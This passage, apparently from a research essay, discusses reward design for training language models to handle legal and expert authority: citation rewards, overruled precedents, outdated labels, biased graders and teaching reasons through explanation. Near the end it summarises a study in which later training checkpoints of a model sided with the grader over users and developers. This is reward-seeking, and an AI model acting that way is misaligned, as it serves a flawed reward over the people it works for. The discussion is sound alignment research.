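One of the rewards in Thomson's training directly penalizes repeated citations. It divides the number of different sources by the sum of the square roots of each source's citation count. For the padded answer above, that is 3 / (√10 + 1 + 1), or about 0.58, compared with 1 before the padding. If a developer multiplied this reward by the authenticity score, the padding would lower the total from 0.67 to 0.53.

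A second Thomson reward checks that each cited source exists, and a third checks whether it supports the claim. A claim earns 1 if the source fully supports it, 0.5 if the source partly supports it, 0.1 if it has no citation, 0.05 if the source is irrelevant and 0 if the source contradicts it. During the first stage of reinforcement learning for the smaller Thomson model, the share of fully supported claims rose from 47% to 65%, and the share without a citation fell from 13% to about 1%.

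Neither check tests whether a case is still good law. On 29 June 2024, the day after the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a model could have cited it to tell a judge to defer to an agency. The case exists and supports the claim, so both checks would have rewarded a wrong answer. A status reward would require checking whether a later decision had overruled the case.

Chen and colleagues do test whether a model recognises that a cited precedent has been overruled and avoids relying on it, even when the user tells it to draft the argument anyway. Their main results average this test with one of whether models notice missing facts in a question. The larger Thomson model scored 60.3% on the combined measure, compared with 66.7% for the Qwen model it was built from. The paper also reports the missing-facts scores separately, so if the combined score is a simple average, the larger Thomson scored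 about 63% on overruled precedents and the original Qwen about 81%. The smaller Thomson improved on its own starting model, from about 42% to 53%. Better-supported citations therefore did not guarantee better handling of overruled cases.

### Judging more than the final answer

Another approach is to reward several qualities of a legal answer separately. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) use three groups of criteria. *Style* covers how closely the wording resembles real Chinese judgments, *Element* covers the parties, facts, statutes and decision, and *Chain* covers the order and soundness of the reasoning. They scored many answers on these criteria, then trained reward models to predict which of two answers would score higher.

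On the *Element* tests, a model trained with the matching reward model averaged 66.7, compared with 60.6 for ordinary training on examples and 60.9 for training with a reward for the correct final answer. The matching reward model did better than the final-answer reward on four of the five parts, including predicting charges and sentence lengths. The final-answer reward did better on naming the statutory articles that apply, scoring 80.5 against 78.6. Which articles apply is a status question with a known answer, so a direct comparison is a natural way to score it.

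To create the *Element* scores, Cai and colleagues had a language model judge the cited statutes without a reference answer. If such a judge treats a repealed article as current, the reward model can learn the mistake and pass it on to the model in training. Giving the judge the text in force on the relevant date would reduce this risk.

Ordinary training on examples raised the model's score for legal style from 3.1 to 7.3 out of 10. Adding the *Style* reward raised it to 8.5, partly by teaching the model to write more like a court. This helps someone drafting a judgment, but it can also make advice with no legal standing sound binding.

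### Rewarding an honest account of the source

A model may have an authoritative document in front of it and still answer from memory. SOAR, a training method from Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, makes the difference visible. Each time the model searches for something, it also answers the same query from memory, without seeing its earlier reasoning. It then receives the search results and its remembered answer side by side, and must declare which one it relied on. Besides the reward for a correct final answer, it earns

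R(match) = γ if the answer agrees with the declared source, and 0 otherwise,

where γ sets the size of the bonus.

Huang and colleagues used general-knowledge questions and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether the model's reasoning was based on the information it had. With Search-R1, an earlier method, the reasoning was ungrounded in 16.1% of cases. Showing the two sources separately cut this to 6.8%, and adding the match reward cut it further to 4.1%. Average accuracy rose from 37% with Search-R1 to 41% with the full method. The gain persisted when the researchers replaced good evidence with misleading text in 5% of the training questions. Accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points for SOAR and by 3.3 to 3.9 points for the three other methods they tested.

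SOAR separates memory from retrieved text, so a supreme court ruling and a lecturer's blog post both count as retrieved. A developer could extend the idea by having the model also label whether a source settles the question or is only evidence about it, and rewarding correct labels. Whoever wrote the question would supply the correct label. In the court example above, the same ruling would need opposite labels depending on what the user asked. None of these experiments tried this, and a model could learn to label sources correctly without letting the labels affect its answer. Training would still have to rely mainly on the reward for the answer itself.

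### Old labels and missing entries

A status label that was correct when written can be wrong a year later. If 2% of the rules in a training set change each year, almost 10% of the labels will be out of date after five years. Training on an outdated label with GRPO makes the correct answer less likely. For example, if a model gives the old rule in six of its eight answers and the new rule in two, the old answers each get an advantage of about +0.58 and the correct ones get −1.73.

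The best protection is to put the date in the question. The answer to "What did the statute require on 1 March 2019?" usually stays the same, though a legislature or court occasionally changes the law retroactively. Fan and colleagues' recitation task works this way. When a user later asks about today's law, the model still has to look up the current version, which is a reason to train it to search and not just memorise answers.

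Gaps in the record are harder to notice. Language models checking citations of internet standards often relied on a register that omitted replacements. If a developer used such a register to create labels, the model would be trained on its omissions. Suppose 10% of the questions concern documents that a later one has replaced, and the register lists only half of the replacements. Then half of the labels for replaced documents are wrong, even though 95% of all labels are right, and those are the questions that should teach the model about supersession. A developer should therefore check the replaced documents separately, and leave a question out of training if the register and the documents disagree.

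### Deference in the wrong place

Habits from training can spread to other subjects. LegalSearch-R1 learned to put dates in its searches on legal tasks, and it also made 537 dated searches on professional examination questions outside those tasks, where the habit was useful. A model that learns to treat the latest official text as the answer when asked what a health agency recommends could just as easily do the same when asked whether the agency's claim about a vaccine is true.

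As a precaution, the developer should vary the question while keeping the authority and the wording of its statement the same. The training set could pair "What does the agency recommend?" with "Do the studies support the recommendation?", and include questions on which the agency is right and questions on which it is wrong. The developer should also keep at least one subject out of training and use it for testing. If a model trained on law and medicine can tell the two kinds of question apart when they concern technical standards, it has probably learned more than which subjects call for deference.

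Overcorrecting is also a danger. If the cited authority is wrong in every training question, the best policy is to ignore authorities completely. Yet in the first example above, never deferring would cost the model 10 points of accuracy on ordinary legal questions. A model can do better than either extreme if it knows when it is unsure. Suppose its 80% accuracy comes from being 99% reliable on half the questions and 61% reliable on the rest, while the authority is right on 90% of both. Keeping its own answer on the first half and deferring on the second earns 0.945. Training needs correct authorities and incorrect ones, on easy questions and hard ones, for the model to discover this. (The same caution applies to removing an authority direction from a model's activations, which acts on the habit without checking whether the deference was justified.)

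Thomson's development may show how training for one purpose can weaken a useful kind of deference. By the same calculation as before, Snowdon, the intermediate version of Qwen with retrained values, scored about 33% on overruled precedents, compared with 81% for Qwen and 63% for the finished Thomson. The retraining included a type of edit that developers commonly use to remove refusals. A model that refuses less may also be more likely to draft the argument a user demands, even when a court has ruled it out. This explanation is a guess, since Chen and colleagues' main results do not isolate the cause.

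### The grader is an authority too

During training, a model earns the reward for any answer the grader accepts. The grader therefore has constitutive authority over the reward but only evidential authority over whether the answer is right. Hart's official scorer is similar, because the scorer's rulings count even when they are mistaken. Unlike a wrong score, which affects one game, a grader's repeated mistakes can change how a model answers millions of later questions.

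A grader may also defer too much to experts. Suppose it accepts 60% of right answers that contradict a famous expert and 70% of the expert's wrong answers. Even a model that is certain the expert is wrong then receives an average reward of 0.60 for saying so and 0.70 for agreeing. The developer could remove the expert's name before grading, but grading a status question requires the speaker's identity, because the same sentence settles the matter if it comes from a supreme court but not if it comes from a lecturer.

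Testing a grader for consistency will not reveal this bias. Chen and colleagues scored the same answers repeatedly and calculated a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR² = variance between answers / variance between repeated scores of one answer

They rejected graders whose scores varied too much by chance, and found that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would improve during training. But a grader that always favors the expert's answer is also perfectly consistent, so to find its bias the developer needs questions with independently known answers, including some that the expert gets wrong.

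A model might also learn to seek the grader's approval instead of the right answer. Holmes defined law as a prediction of what the courts will do, and a model in training has a similar incentive to predict what the grader will do. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training, and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training sided more with the grader.

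The researchers created the conflict deliberately and used one training run, so the result does not show how strong the tendency is in other models. It does suggest that longer training can make a flawed grader more influential. If a model believes its grader favours official bodies, it may repeat an agency's false claim even when its own reading of the evidence is better. This would look like ordinary trust in the agency. Researchers could distinguish the two by keeping the agency's statement fixed and varying what the model believes about the grader.

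The risk of rewarding a false answer is small with a proof checker, provided that the formal statement is right. It is larger with a dated legal record, which may be incomplete, and largest with a language model grading evidence. Developers therefore have good reason to use outcomes for merits questions when they can, although results from a clinical trial may take years.

### Teaching cases or teaching reasons

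All these rewards train the model through examples. Developers could instead explain to it why a final court's ruling settles what the law requires while a mathematician's opinion does not settle a theorem, and hope that it applies the reason to subjects it has not seen.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared methods of this general kind for reducing misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself, even though giving advice is a different task. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

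That favours teaching reasons, but the experiments were about misbehaviour, and deference may work differently. A model can explain supersession well and still miss that a particular guideline has expired. To find the rule in force, it needs practice with records and dates, which it can't get from an essay on authority. Teaching through cases can also transfer, as LegalSearch-R1's dated searches on unfamiliar examinations show. Cases may transfer best when the model can earn the reward only by using the general principle.

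A fairly simple experiment could compare training on examples with training on explanations. Researchers could train one copy of a model on paired status and merits questions from law and medicine, a second on explanations of the difference, and a third on both, giving each the same amount of training. They could then test all three on technical standards and on the laws of an imaginary country. If the second copy explained the distinction well but still followed the court on merits questions, explanations alone would not be enough. If the first copy did well in law and medicine but not on standards, it would have learned the subjects instead of the principle.
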